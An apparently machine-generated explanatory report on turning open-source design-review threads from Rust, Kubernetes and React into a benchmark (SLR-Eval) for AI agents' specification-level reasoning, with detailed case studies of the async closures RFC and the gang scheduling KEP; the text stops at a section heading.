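# Open-source RFC discussions as a test of whether AI agents can review software designs

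## What an RFC process is and why it can supply test material

A Request for Comments (RFC) is a written design proposal posted for public review before a large change to a software project goes ahead. Many open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer changes to, require RFCs for such changes. These proposals are called KEPs in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, and PEPs in the Python programming language. An author explains what should change and why, other people look for problems, and the project's maintainers, who have the authority to accept changes, decide what happens.

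The discussion usually stays online afterwards, so each proposal has a dated first draft and a record of what experienced engineers thought was wrong with it. Researchers have begun to use these records to test AI agents, which are language models run inside a program that lets them read files, search and execute commands. The agent reads the first draft and lists the problems it finds, and a grader checks that list against the problems reviewers raised at the time.

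### Proposals and patches

Most contributions to a software project are patches, which change particular lines of code. Developers can run the patched code to see whether it passes its tests. A design proposal is a document, mostly prose, about what the system should do. Often there is no code to run yet, and other programs may depend for years on the behaviour the readers agree to.

PEP 618, a May 2020 proposal to change Python's zip function, is a small example. The function pairs up the items of two or more lists and stops without warning at the end of the shortest, which can hide mistakes. The proposal suggested an optional check that the lengths match. The code for such a check is short, but the design questions take longer to settle. Should the check be an option on zip or a separate function? If it is optional, will the people who most need it remember to switch it on? What should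 happen if the check fails after the program has already used some of the pairs? A test suite can't answer these questions, because someone has to decide what the correct behavior is before writing the tests.

Each project has its own rules, but the sequence is much the same everywhere. The author publishes the initial proposal, the first public version of the design document. Maintainers and others then ask questions, point out missing cases and suggest alternatives in a review thread on a forum, a mailing list or a code-hosting site such as GitHub. The author revises the document in response, and the maintainers accept or reject it. If they accept it, someone implements the design. Sometimes part of the code exists before the review starts, as in Linux, where developers send their proposals as series of patches.

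In this report, a deficiency is a problem that reviewers raised with the initial proposal, and a revision is a change agreed on during review to resolve a deficiency. Some deficiencies never get a revision because the thread ends without agreement.

### What specification-level reasoning means

In *SpecBench*, Hamblin, Jayarajan and colleagues (2026) call the skill a reviewer needs here specification-level reasoning, which means judging and improving what a system should do rather than writing code for behaviour that someone has already decided on. They published the first version of their benchmark, a set of tasks with a common scoring method, in May 2026 and later rewrote it under the name SLR-Eval.

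For the rewritten version, the criteria for a good specification come from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international standard for requirements engineering, which is the work of finding out and writing down what a system must do. A specification should be well defined, consistent and effective.

A design is well defined if it covers the necessary cases and is clear enough that two competent programmers would not build materially different things from it. It is consistent if it does not contradict itself or conflict with the system's existing interfaces, guarantees and design principles. It is effective if building exactly what the document describes would achieve the proposal's goal.

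A design can miss its own goal even when programmers implement it perfectly, which is easy to overlook. For example, a Kubernetes proposal from September 2025 dealt with jobs made of several parts that must all run at once. One of its goals was that two such jobs would never block each other, each holding some of the machines while waiting for the rest. The initial proposal placed the parts on machines one at a time, and reviewers objected that this could not by itself prevent the blockage.

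The list in the May version was slightly different: complete, unambiguous, consistent and correct. "Correct" added little, because that version described an incorrect proposal as one that contradicts other information or earlier documents, which is close to the meaning it gave "inconsistent". Whether the design would achieve its purpose is a better question, but it is harder to answer from the text alone because it requires knowledge of the existing code and the project's priorities. The Rust community, for instance, is strict about memory safety, while React's maintainers put weight on keeping its programming interface stable.

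### Why measure it now

The best-known tests of coding agents measure whether they can write working patches. In SWE-bench, the agent gets a project's code and a real GitHub issue, writes a patch, and succeeds if the patched code passes the project's tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked. The best score on that subset rose from 4.4% to 97% by September 2026.

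Memorisation accounts for some of the rise in scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, and The Decoder reported that many tasks and solutions had leaked into training data. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 and one model each from Anthropic and Google had memorised some of the original fixes. But scores also rose quickly on SWE-bench Pro, the longer and more realistic test that OpenAI recommended instead. OpenAI found that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on that test's 731 public tasks in eight months.

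The older leaderboard also no longer separates the top agents. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the official results task by task in *Coding Agents Have Converged*. The entries date only from 2023 to 2025, and the best of them score 79.2%, well below the latest figure. Even so, the top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, leaving only 164 on which any of them differed. Among the top thirty, a statistical test found no significant difference between any entry and the one ranked next to it.

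Harder coding tests would be one answer, and several exist, but what current tests have in common is a better reason for a different kind of test. Hamblin and colleagues surveyed model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI from October 2025 to October 2026. Thirty-nine releases reported at least one public coding benchmark, and together they used 26 different ones. The researchers sorted these benchmarks by whether each task states the required behaviour in advance (as an issue, a description, a contest problem or a reference program) and is graded only on whether the agent achieved it.

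Twenty-four of the 26 benchmarks work that way. The exceptions are SWE-Atlas Codebase QnA, which consists of questions about existing code, and CursorBench, a private set of tasks that includes code review and codebase understanding as well as ordinary coding. The researchers found no benchmark whose public documentation describes tasks about whether the required behaviour is itself sound.

They did this sorting themselves while making the case for a new benchmark, and a few of the 24 are not clear-cut. WebDev Arena ranks web applications by human votes. ProgramBench lets the agent choose the internal design of an entire program but scores only the program's behaviour. The survey also leaves out developers' internal tests, so some developers may well be measuring design judgement privately. The finding seems right as a description of what developers publish.

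People have started to give agents this kind of work. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex offer a planning mode, in which the agent and a developer work out a specification before the agent writes any code. A high SWE-bench score is a poor guide to how good the plan will be.

### What design flaws cost

The usual argument for reviewing a design is that mistakes in it take a lot of work to fix later. Two studies give some figures for this, but both need careful interpretation.

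In *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems*, Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues (2018) examined 136 failures in 25 widely used distributed systems, such as databases and message queues that run on many machines. Every failure involved a network partition, a fault that cuts some of the machines off from others. Among the failures taken from the projects' issue trackers, about 47% required redesigning a mechanism, such as the protocol that machines in a MongoDB database use to elect a leader. Another 32% needed only a fix to the implementation, and developers had not resolved the rest. Design flaws took an average of 205 days to fix, compared with 81 days for implementation flaws.

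Those are calendar days from when a developer acknowledged the failure until it was fixed, so they may include time when nobody was working on it. The researchers removed outliers and excluded tickets marked minor or trivial. The comparison is also partly circular, because they counted a failure as a design flaw when its patch made significant changes to a mechanism's logic, design or protocol, and such a patch takes longer to write whatever the original mistake was. So the ratio of 2.5 to 1 is a rough indication for one family of faults.

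Alquraan and colleagues thought that design reviews could have prevented most of the failures, but they also said that such systems generally go through several design and code reviews already. If so, those reviews missed these problems. This is a reason to add another reviewer, human or machine. It also suggests that past reviews could be an incomplete answer key, since the reviewers may have raised only some of the problems.

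The other study, *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), is a survey in which people at 228 companies in ten countries chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21 problems with requirements. Incomplete or hidden requirements came first, chosen at 109 companies (48%), and 43 of those called the problem a major cause of project failure. Requirements so abstract that they allow several interpretations got 76 mentions, and inconsistent requirements got 44. These problems resemble the failures of definition and consistency that SLR-Eval describes.

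It is less certain how far this carries over to open-source design. The survey dates from 2014 and 2015. One invited respondent answered for each company, or for one unit of a large company, and 74 of the 228 companies were Brazilian. The survey measures practitioners' beliefs about what causes trouble. Many of them also worked for customers. Poor communication with the customer came second on the list, and more respondents blamed it for failed projects than blamed incomplete requirements. An RFC author, by contrast, mostly deals with fellow engineers who can read the code.

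### From review thread to test

The basic method recreates the project as it stood when the author published the initial proposal. Researchers give the agent that proposal, the project's code from just before it, and whatever earlier proposals and discussions they could save. They delete everything later from the agent's workspace and cut off its internet access so that it cannot look up the thread. For PEP 618, the agent would get Python as it stood in spring 2020. The agent then lists the deficiencies it sees and, in SLR-Eval, proposes a concrete revision for each. Other language models compare its list with what the reviewers raised and settled on, since an agent and a reviewer will rarely word the same objection the same way.

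This puts the agent in roughly the position of a reviewer when the RFC was first posted, but human reviewers had advantages the agent lacks. They could question the author, read each other's comments and come back a week later with a better objection. A perfect score would mean matching what the whole group arrived at together, which few individual reviewers would manage.

Hamblin and colleagues claim that RFC threads have four advantages as test material: they have real complexity, they show the participants' reasoning, they carry the authority of experts, and new ones keep appearing. All four advantages are plausible, but each has problems.

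SLR-Eval's 58 proposals have real complexity in the sense that nobody invented them for a test. They come from Linux, Python, Rust, React, Kubernetes and two machine-learning systems, TVM and vLLM, all in production use. Their complexity varies a good deal. One of the Rust proposals adds a single compiler flag, while React's Server Components changed where the parts of a web page run.

Reviewers in a public thread have to persuade one another in writing, which makes their reasoning visible. The threads in SLR-Eval are long, with an average of 94 comments and 15 reviewers, but the proposals were chosen because they had drawn substantial discussion, so the ordinary RFC probably differs. The number of comments is also a poor measure of how many objections a thread contains. The thread on zip yielded three items about deficiencies and three about revisions, while the one on a Kubernetes proposal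 for jobs that must run all at once yielded 36 and 34.

The case for treating the reviewers as experts is their experience, which the researchers put at 4.3 years in the project and 559 commits (saved changes to the code). People with that history know the system, and their decision determines what the project will accept. But they may have missed problems, and the design they chose may not have been the only good one. An agent's criticism that matches nothing in the thread may therefore still be valid, so the benchmark neither rewards nor penalizes it.

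After what happened to SWE-bench Verified, the most important advantage of RFCs is their steady supply. Projects keep publishing proposals, so a benchmark can in principle always use threads that are newer than a model's training data. SLR-Eval does not do so yet. Its proposals date from 2014 to 2025, and their threads were on the public web before the researchers ran their tests in 2026. Deleting files from a workspace does not remove anything a model learned from those threads in training. Turning new threads into test material also takes labour. For SLR-Eval's 58 proposals, two researchers each checked all 1,709 draft answer-key items against the original discussions, and together they changed or dropped about a quarter.

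## Rust: proposals decided by team consensus in a pull request

Rust is a programming language whose compiler catches many memory errors before a program runs. Its developers review design proposals in pull requests, GitHub pages that show a proposed change to some files and let people comment on it. The draft, the edits and the arguments about them are all in one place. React's maintainers later borrowed much of this process.

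### From draft to decision

According to the README of the Rust Project's RFC repository, a change needs an RFC if it is "substantial". That includes changes to the language's syntax or meaning (other than bug fixes), removals of language features and additions to the standard library. Speed-ups, refactoring and changes that only Rust's own developers would notice are exempt. The language team is stricter and, under the Rust Project's *RFC policy* for language design, treats even a new lint (a compiler warning about suspicious code) as a change to the language.

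Authors usually try out an idea on the project's chat server or forum before filling in a template. The template has sections for a summary, the motivation, an explanation for users, a more technical explanation, drawbacks, rationale and alternatives, prior art, unresolved questions and future possibilities. An agent that reads the draft therefore starts with the author's list of weaknesses, so the interesting objections are the ones the author didn't list.

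The language team looks at a new pull request within a week. It assigns a member to guide the proposal, postpones it, or closes it if the team is sure it doesn't want the change. If the proposal stays open, discussion and revision continue until a team member thinks the trade-offs are clear enough for a decision. That member then moves for a final comment period and recommends merging, closing or postponing the proposal. Participants don't all have to agree, but someone must already have argued for that outcome in the thread.

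The final comment period starts only after team members sign off by ticking checkboxes, which a bot posts for each member. The README requires every member's approval, while the language team's page, the Rust Project's *FCP decisions*, requires only enough ticks to satisfy the bot's rules. Members and the team's advisors can also register a blocking concern, which stops the decision until someone resolves it. Usually the person who raised the concern withdraws it, perhaps after a change to the text. Otherwise someone else can propose a written resolution, and the team votes on it. A member who wants to block the resolution needs a colleague to second the objection, so one person can't block a decision indefinitely.

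The period lasts ten calendar days and is usually quiet, although a substantial new argument can send the proposal back for more work. After acceptance, someone merges the document and opens a tracking issue, a page for following the implementation. The template for this page in the Rust Project's *RFC Merge Procedure* includes a list of the RFC's unresolved questions so that nobody forgets them. Acceptance allows people to build the feature. Later, the team decides separately whether to stabilise it, which means including it in ordinary releases and promising to keep it working.

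### What the rules preserve

The README's most useful rule for a test-builder forbids authors from squashing commits (combining several into one) once they are visible in the pull request. Squashing in Git, the system that stores the files, removes the intermediate versions from the history. Authors must instead add each revision as a new commit and explain it in a comment. This preserves the first draft and often lets a researcher work out which criticism led to which edit.

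When team members discuss an RFC in a meeting, someone must post a summary in the pull request, and if the thread doesn't make the reasons for the final decision clear, the team must add them. Long threads usually also get a summary comment before the motion for a final comment period. Because a participant wrote that comment while the arguments were fresh, it is useful for checking an answer key. It is still a poor replacement for reading the thread, since a summary of the main disagreements will probably leave out a small mistake that the author fixed in the first week.

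Blocking concerns come closest to ready-made test items. Under the language team's rules, a written resolution must summarise the concern well enough for the person who raised it to recognise it, list any changes to the proposal and give reasons, so it nearly pairs a deficiency with its revision. The team last revised these rules in April 2026, which is later than any proposal in SLR-Eval. Older threads have named concerns, but their resolutions may be no more than a short comment.

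### What makes the threads hard to use

Rust's rules preserve the discussion but don't organize it. In *We need to talk about RFCs*, Rust developer Nick Cameron praised the quality of the best comments but thought the process needed serious reform. Leaving a comment takes far less effort than reading a proposal carefully, and GitHub shows comments in the order they arrived. As a thread gets longer, fewer people read all of it and more people repeat earlier points. Anyone building a test from these threads has to merge the repeats, or one popular complaint will become several test items.

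Important objections can also come late. Cameron described threads that begin with many low-value comments, go quiet for a long time, and then fill with requests for substantial changes around the final comment period, because the key decision makers waited until then to comment. The README partly supports this account, noting that team members often don't read an RFC in full depth until sign-off. The first few weeks of a thread are therefore a poor sample of the experts' views.

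Other objections are raised before the pull request opens. According to Cameron, working groups and forum regulars have done most of the collaborative design by then, and reviewers are expected mostly to polish details. Problems caught during that early work appear in neither the first public draft nor the thread, so the ones left for an agent to find may be subtler or just less important.

Cameron also noticed that reviewers find it much easier to ask an author for more rigour, explanation and up-front design than for less. An answer key made from their requests would have the same bias, and an agent that asked for more detail about everything would get some credit for it. His essay is one experienced participant's view, with little data beyond a count of 54 RFCs that had been open for more than a year, but the habits he describes are familiar to anyone who has followed a long online discussion.

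The language team had a related complaint. In proposing an extra step before the RFC, the "major change proposal", the Rust Project pointed out that an RFC's text changes during the discussion, sometimes dramatically. Anyone arriving late has to separate current comments from stale ones about earlier drafts. For someone building a test, the stale comments are often the valuable ones, since they may describe faults in the first draft that the author has since fixed. Comments about text the author added later are a problem, because an agent that sees only the first draft can't find faults in that text.

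The team's remedy was to work out designs in small groups on its chat server and bring only polished ones to the RFC repository. This would make the RFC threads shorter and easier to follow, but it would also move much of the criticism out of them.

### Async closures: one thread in detail

Most of these difficulties appear in RFC 3668, which the language team approved in the summer of 2024, less than six weeks after its first draft.

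A closure is an unnamed function that can use variables from the code around it. Calling an async function returns a future instead of doing the work straight away. The future is an object that represents the unfinished work, and other code can wait for it. Programs that spend a lot of time waiting for networks or databases use futures heavily, and their programmers wanted closures that return them.

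Rust programmers could already write an ordinary closure that returned a future, but the Rust Project's merged text of the RFC describes two problems with this. The first arises, for example, when a program looks up each city's country and adds it to a list. The closure can use the list, but its future can't borrow it, meaning hold a temporary reference to it, so the compiler rejects the program. The second problem affects functions that accept a closure as an argument. The programmer had to describe the closure and its future separately, and couldn't describe a future that depends on borrowed text supplied anew with each call. People worked around these limits by copying data or allocating extra memory.

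Michael Goulet, whose GitHub name is compiler-errors, proposed real async closures, written `async || {}`. He also proposed `async Fn()`, a trait bound that lets a function require an async closure as its argument, just as `Fn()` does for ordinary closures.

The pull request contains 25 commits, made by compiler-errors and traviscross (2024) between 1 and 23 July. (traviscross is Travis Cross, who ran the team's design meetings.) Sixteen of the commits date from the first three days. Many correct wording, but some add arguments, such as why existing functions that return futures should satisfy the new bound. On 10 July Goulet expanded the discussion of a drawback: programmers can't name the type of future that an async closure returns, so some existing library functions can't adopt the feature. The choice of first draft matters because a test that started from the text of 4 July would already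 contain answers to questions that early readers may have asked.

The hardest argument was about the name of the bound. In the notes of a July design meeting, *Fleshed out async fn sugar*, Josh Triplett of the language team objected that `async Fn` contains the name `Fn` but is a different thing, because a program can't always pass an async closure to a function that expects an `Fn`. He also worried that the syntax would set a precedent for putting `async` before any trait, which the team had not agreed to. Goulet replied that programmers already make a function async by writing `async` before it and should be able to do the same with a bound.

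The notes record seven people's votes on a scale from +1 to −1, where −1 meant "I would block this". Five gave `async Fn` +1, one gave it +0, and Triplett gave it −1. Triplett gave the alternative, `AsyncFn`, +0.75, but Goulet gave it −1. The group agreed to leave the question open.

On 20 July, Cross added a section to the RFC arguing that `AsyncFn` would restrict Rust's future choices just as much as `async Fn`. A reviewer replied with a case the section hadn't considered, in which `async` gained a meaning in front of some other trait but never in front of `Fn`. The merged text doesn't include the section. Triplett's objection applies to the 1 July draft, so it belongs in an answer key for that draft. The reply to Cross was part of the same dispute, but it doesn't belong in the key because it was about text added 19 days later.

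On 23 July Goulet changed the RFC to allow for the lack of consensus. The merged version still uses `async Fn` in its examples, but it lists the name as an unresolved question, along with the order in which `async` and other modifiers should appear. It also calls for a later report on any code that breaks when programmers switch to the new closures. Triplett had asked that the experimental version treat the two names equally, and both names worked when Goulet (2024) invited people to test the feature that August in *Async Closures MVP*.

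The team continued the argument at a September gathering, where members leaned towards `async Fn` as part of a larger plan to allow `async` in front of other traits, according to the Rust Project's notes, *Meetup 2024* (2024). Niko Matsakis, also on the language team, turned the plan into a separate RFC. *Flavor RFC* (2024), the notes of an October meeting, includes an objection from that RFC's thread that some traits have several incompatible async versions and a special syntax would favour one of them. The plan didn't reach consensus, and the team chose `AsyncFn` because it could still become an alias if Rust later adopted `async Fn`, as the Rust Project (2024) explained in its November progress update.

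A reviewer raised another objection in the RFC thread, asking whether the bound should require a closure to return a future or accept anything that can be converted into one (`IntoFuture` in Rust). The team discussed this in a meeting and kept the stricter requirement so that the bound would match what async closures return. Cross posted the reasoning in the thread, as the rules require, but nobody added it to the RFC, which made the objection harder to find afterwards.

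Six months later, when the feature was already in beta, Eric Holk (eholk) asked the team to reconsider, in *Delay stabilizing async closures to consider if they should return impl IntoFuture* (2025). He had consulted two team members, including Cross, and neither remembered discussing the point during stabilisation. Other contributors then found the old exchange. Cross thought Holk's question was broader than that exchange because it also covered what the closures themselves should return. Goulet was upset that it came up so late and argued that the change would make async closures incompatible with existing libraries. On 5 February 2025, the team decided to go ahead as planned.

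Matsakis pointed out in that discussion that the RFC did not explain the choice. A researcher would have to read the thread to find this objection, because comparing the first draft with the merged text would not reveal it. The answer key would also have to record that the team rejected the objection, or an agent could earn credit for recommending a change that the experts had considered and turned down.

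The Rust Project's *Rust 1.85.0* (2025) announced the finished feature on 20 February, with `async || {}` closures and the `AsyncFn` family of bounds. The bound was written `async Fn` in the first draft, left undecided in the accepted RFC, and released as `AsyncFn`. An agent that read the 1 July draft and recommended `AsyncFn` would have predicted the released name, but the review decided only to leave the name open. A test-builder has to choose which outcome counts as the correct answer, and the accepted RFC is the more natural choice because the later decision depended on months of discussion about other features.

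## Kubernetes: enhancement proposals and the gang scheduling review

Kubernetes developers also review designs in pull requests, but proposal authors fill in a much longer form than Rust's, and a feature passes through several stages before users can rely on it. Reviewers therefore ask for sections the author left blank, and when they find a serious problem, they can let an experimental version go ahead on condition that someone fixes the problem before the next stage. Reviewers made many comments of both kinds on a gang scheduling proposal in September and October 2025.

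### The KEP process

Kubernetes' special interest groups (SIGs) are responsible for areas such as scheduling, testing and documentation. For each release, they tell the release team which features they plan to work on. Every feature needs a Kubernetes Enhancement Proposal (KEP), which must be approved in the first weeks of the release cycle. Kirsten Garrison, a lead of the group that maintains the process, explained in Kubernetes' *Spotlight on SIG Architecture* that a KEP needs approval from the SIG's own reviewers, a team that reviews programming interfaces and a production readiness team.

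Each KEP has a status. According to course notes by the training company KodeKloud, a KEP is provisional once the SIG has accepted it as a proposal, and implementable once approvers have cleared it for building. It becomes implemented when the work is finished. A KEP can also be deferred, rejected, withdrawn or replaced. Under the Kubernetes release rules, a KEP can go into a release only if it is implementable, uses the latest template, and has a detailed test plan and a completed production readiness review. Otherwise the release team drops the feature, and its supporters must request an exception.

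A Kubernetes feature normally starts as alpha, moves to beta and then becomes stable, which Kubernetes developers call general availability. People use alpha features at their own risk, because developers can replace an alpha interface without a deprecation period. Later stages have stricter requirements. For example, the checklist in *KEP-4671*, the gang scheduling proposal, requires a feature's tests to run for at least two weeks without random failures before the feature can become stable.

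Authors keep updating the same document through every stage. The history section of KEP-4671 has entries up to November 2026, more than a year after the first draft, so the current text doesn't reliably show what the reviewers settled in 2025.

The template has sections for goals and non-goals, user stories, risks, design details, a test plan, criteria for reaching each stage, upgrades and downgrades, drawbacks, and alternatives. It grew as the project matured, and Garrison counted the production readiness review among the major additions.

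### Production readiness

Before this review existed, a feature's developers and their SIG largely decided for themselves what it had to achieve before release. People who run Kubernetes clusters had no clear say, and developers sometimes overlooked their needs. Kubernetes' *KEP-1194* (2019) introduced a questionnaire and a separate team of reviewers, who check that operators can monitor a feature, support it and switch it off if it causes failures. After a pilot in two releases, the questionnaire became compulsory in v1.19. *KEP-1194* identifies delay as the main risk. It considers a delay appropriate if a feature needs more work, but harmful if the team has too few reviewers.

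The questions cover how an operator can turn the feature off in a live cluster, what happens to work that already depends on it, what measurements should prompt a rollback, and how someone can tell that the feature is working.

The current Kubernetes answers for gang scheduling are fairly detailed. Operators control the feature with a configuration switch called a feature gate. Turning it off makes the scheduler place pods one at a time again, but the group definitions that users have created stay in storage. Signs of trouble include a jump in scheduling errors, repeated restarts of the scheduler, and longer waits for ordinary pods. Before the beta release, developers switched the feature on, off and on again by hand. A single pod from a group of two waited for the second pod when the feature was on and started immediately when it was off.

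### Blank sections and postponed problems

Few of those answers were in the initial proposal. Hamblin and colleagues extracted 15 deficiencies from the review thread for the May version of their benchmark. One was a nearly empty test plan, and a reviewer with the GitHub name soltysh wanted at least a list of planned tests. Another was that the proposal gave the status information only as "TBD" and left the monitoring questions blank, so an operator could not have told whether a group was still waiting, had timed out or had failed.

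Anyone with the template could find both problems by looking for blanks, without knowing anything about scheduling. The problems still matter, because an operator who can't see why a job hasn't started can't do much about it. But an agent that reports them has mostly shown that it can check a form, and any project with a long compulsory template will produce some test items like this. The production readiness rules also require less of the form to be filled in at alpha than at beta.

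An objection about feature gates looked just as bureaucratic but turned out to matter more. The proposal had two gates, one for the new API and one for the scheduler's behaviour, and dom4ha asked why it needed both. Another participant, wojtek-t, defended the split, and it survived the review. The developers merged the gates in v1.37 because they had concluded that the split was artificial and that turning on only the API gate could give confusing results.

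The stages also change what it means to resolve a deficiency. In a project that decides once, reviewers who find a serious flaw have to get it fixed or reject the design. Kubernetes reviewers can instead accept the flaw in alpha and make the fix a condition for beta. This is sensible engineering, because people learn from the experimental version. As a result, reviewers often resolve a problem by accepting a promise to fix it later, so an answer key has to record the stage by which the fix is due.

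### The problem of placing pods one at a time

A pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs, holds one or more containers (packaged programs) that share a machine. The scheduler chooses a machine, or node, for each pod. One of the reviewers, helayoty, explains in *Workload-Aware Scheduling in Kubernetes 1.36* that the scheduler takes one pod from a queue, filters out unsuitable nodes, scores the others, binds the pod to the best one and moves on to the next pod.

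This works well for a website, where each pod can answer requests while others are still starting. But in distributed training of an AI model, the processes constantly exchange results, so none can make progress until all of them are running.

Hamblin and colleagues illustrate the danger with a cluster of four GPUs and two groups, A and B, of four pods each. Every pod needs one GPU. If the scheduler takes pods from the two groups in turn, each group has two GPUs after four steps and none are left. Neither group can start computing without two more, and neither gives up the two it has, so both wait indefinitely in a deadlock. The cluster could have run A first and B afterwards.

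Gang scheduling places a whole group or none of it. For example, group A gets all four GPUs, while group B holds none and starts after A finishes.

At least four tools outside the standard scheduler, including Volcano and Kueue, already offered gang scheduling in 2025. KEP-4671 proposed adding it to the standard scheduler so that AI jobs could run on any Kubernetes cluster without add-ons. Reviewers asked what the built-in version would offer that the existing tools did not, but participants never settled on a comparison in the thread. The current KEP refers to one in a separate design document.

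### Three decisions in the first draft

The initial proposal, pull request 5558 in the project's enhancements repository, introduced a new kind of object called a Workload. A Workload describes an application's pods to the scheduler but doesn't create them. It divides the pods into one or more groups, each with a minimum number of pods that must start together. The proposal's sample had one group with a minimum of 100 pods and a timeout of 60 seconds. Three decisions in the proposal led to much of the argument that followed.

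The first issue was what a group is. According to the draft, each group "can be independently gang scheduled". This might mean only that each group has its own settings, or that one group may run while another group of the same application can't. The difference matters for an application with one group of pods that trains a model and another that feeds it data. If only the training group starts, it occupies expensive GPUs and does nothing. The draft did not make clear which meaning was intended.

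The second decision was to keep placing pods one at a time and add two barriers. One barrier keeps a group's pods out of the queue until enough of them exist. The scheduler then picks a node for each pod and reserves space there. The other barrier holds the pod at that point until enough of its group also have space reserved.

In the four-GPU example, all eight pods exist, so both groups pass the first barrier. The scheduler can still reserve two GPUs for A and two for B, leaving both groups waiting at the second barrier. When the timeout expires, they release their GPUs, which prevents a permanent deadlock. But if both groups try again together, they can block each other again, and this cycle, called a livelock, can go on for a long time. The proposal's goals included preventing such blockages, so the design was ineffective.

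Placing pods separately can also make the scheduler miss an arrangement that works. For example, one node might have two free GPUs and another might have one. If the scheduler first puts a one-GPU pod on the node with two, a second pod that needs two GPUs won't fit on either node, even though both pods would have fitted if the first had gone on the other node.

The third decision was to let each application set its own timeout. Reviewers asked when the timeout would start, what it would measure and what would happen when it expired. The authors had written that the scheduler "stops trying" to place the group, but did not make clear whether it would ever try to place the pods again.

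Worse, the timeout was meant to free resources for other applications, but the user whose application held those resources chose how long it lasted. A user who chose an hour could keep half the cluster idle for that long. Letting users set the timeout therefore conflicted with both its purpose and the scheduler's job of sharing a cluster among users who may not know or trust each other.

### What the reviewers settled

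On 23 September 2025, ricardomaraschini asked whether the scheduler would hold back every group until all of them met their minimum. The answer was no, because groups are independent and pods that need each other must belong to the same group. This easily cleared up the ambiguity in the group definition, but it did not help applications that need different kinds of groups to run together.

The placement problem was much harder, and the reviewers split the work on it between alpha and beta. They kept the two barriers for alpha but required a new scheduling phase for beta. This phase would consider all of a group's pods together, against a single snapshot of the cluster, and find places for them before committing any. Each pod would then go through the usual checks on its place. If any pod failed, the scheduler would work out the whole placement again rather than keep part of the group waiting.

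The participants handled preemption, which means evicting lower-priority pods to make room for more important ones, in a similar way. If an important group of four pods needs space, the scheduler might evict running pods to make room for two members and then find that it can't place the other two. The evicted pods have then lost their work for nothing, and the same thing may happen at the next attempt. The reviewers sanposhiho and dom4ha pressed this point in late September. The participants agreed that in beta, the scheduler must not evict anything for a group until it has found a feasible placement for every member. They left the eviction of a running group as a unit to a separate proposal.

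The alpha API no longer includes the timeout field. If the scheduler needs a timeout, it belongs in the cluster-wide settings. The Kubernetes proposal still lists the field among its rejected alternatives because most users would not know what value to choose. It also questions whether the field would be useful after beta, presumably because a scheduler that places whole groups at once has less reason to leave part of a group waiting.

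The draft also left open how a pod joins a group. Either the Workload would select pods by their labels, or each pod would have a field naming its group. Reviewers pointed out that labels might match no group, which would be awkward to report to the user. They chose the field and made it immutable. If pods could change groups, the scheduler might find room for a whole gang and then lose a member halfway through. A group's size can change, but a change made during a scheduling decision may not take effect until the next one.

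The draft proposal marked how pods join a group as an unresolved question. The later answer key still counts this as a deficiency, so an agent can earn credit for repeating an open question already marked in the draft. Finding the answer the reviewers chose, and a good reason for it, requires more thought.

The review left some questions for future work. On 6 October, for example, ahg-g asked how gang scheduling would work with autoscalers, which add machines to a cluster when pods are waiting. The current KEP lists this as a non-goal that is likely to become a goal of a later proposal.

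### From alpha to beta

Kubernetes released gang scheduling as alpha in v1.35. The Kubernetes Enhancement Proposal (KEP) lists eight requirements for an ideal version, and the developers deliberately addressed only the first: the scheduler must not start part of a gang if it can't place the rest. They moved the beta from v1.36 to v1.37 and, in November 2026, postponed the stable version from v1.38 to v1.39. The feature remains off by default, according to Kubernetes' *Gang Scheduling*.

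Later proposals took up the postponed problems. Kubernetes' *KEP-5710* covers evicting groups as a unit, which the developers later made a condition for the gang scheduling beta. It now shares a feature gate with gang scheduling, so neither can become stable without the other. *KEP-6012* proposes an object for combining several groups, for the applications that the 2025 answer on group definition left out.

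The developers also changed some of the decisions made in the review. In early 2026, *KEP-5832* separated groups from the Workload object. A Workload with many groups could exceed the 1.5 MB limit on a stored object, and every status change in any group would have required rewriting the whole object. The reviewers had agreed that a pod should name both its group and its Workload, but it now names only its group.

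The beta scheduler takes a single snapshot and considers the whole group, as the reviewers required. However, pods that have been assigned a machine go directly to binding, without the second round of checks that the reviewers had planned. The developers recognised that a machine could fail in the meantime and judged the extra risk acceptable. The default method still works through the pods in a fixed order, so it can miss a workable placement when the pods in a group differ.

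These later changes raise the same difficulty as Rust's `AsyncFn`. An agent that recommended separate group objects in September 2025 would have anticipated the current design but disagreed with the reviewers.

Hamblin and colleagues counted at least 23 merged pull requests and about 32,800 changed lines within a year. The line count may include code that Kubernetes' tools generate from interface definitions, so it only roughly measures the programmers' effort. Some of the work replaced parts of the alpha version that its reviewers had accepted as temporary.

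## React: proposals published after most of the design work

Facebook (now Meta) created React, a JavaScript library for building user interfaces, mainly web pages. React's maintainers follow roughly the same sequence as Rust's, but they usually open the pull request much later in the design process. This changes which objections appear in the thread and who makes them.

### Two kinds of proposal

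The React team adopted RFCs in December 2017. In *Introducing the React RFC Process*, Clark (2017) named the Yarn, Ember and Rust processes as the inspiration and said that core team members and the community would design new features together. Anyone could submit a proposal without knowing React's internals or offering to write the code.

According to the current README of the React RFC repository, getting an RFC accepted is hard because React has few features and each must work with all the others, and even people who work on React full time need more than a year to learn enough to write a good RFC. Contributors need an RFC for new programming interfaces, removals of released features and new recommended ways of writing React code, but not for new warnings.

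The final comment period lasts three calendar days, compared with ten in Rust, and a significant change to the text may start a new one. An accepted RFC becomes "active", which means the team agrees with it in principle, but nobody has to build it and the team may still decide not to release it. The README has no equivalent of Rust's ban on squashing commits, so a researcher may have more trouble recovering the first draft.

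React team members wrote most of the RFCs that the team has merged. They submit them after months or years of design, discussion and experiment, to preview a feature and collect feedback. Community RFCs come at the beginning of the design work, and the team doesn't merge most of them, usually because the design has gaps, fits poorly with React's other features, or reflects a different view of what React should include. But the team goes back to these threads when it starts work on a related feature, so a community proposal can be useful even if it isn't accepted.

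According to the README, the React team holds its own proposals and outside ones to the same standard, and its own only seem to pass easily because it dropped 98% of its ideas before this stage. No count supports that figure, so it probably means "nearly all". Few proposals of either kind are accepted. One copy of the repository contains 19 merged proposals, the newest numbered 227. The acceptance rate is higher than 19 in 227 because GitHub also numbers issues and small corrections.

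### Objections that survive private review

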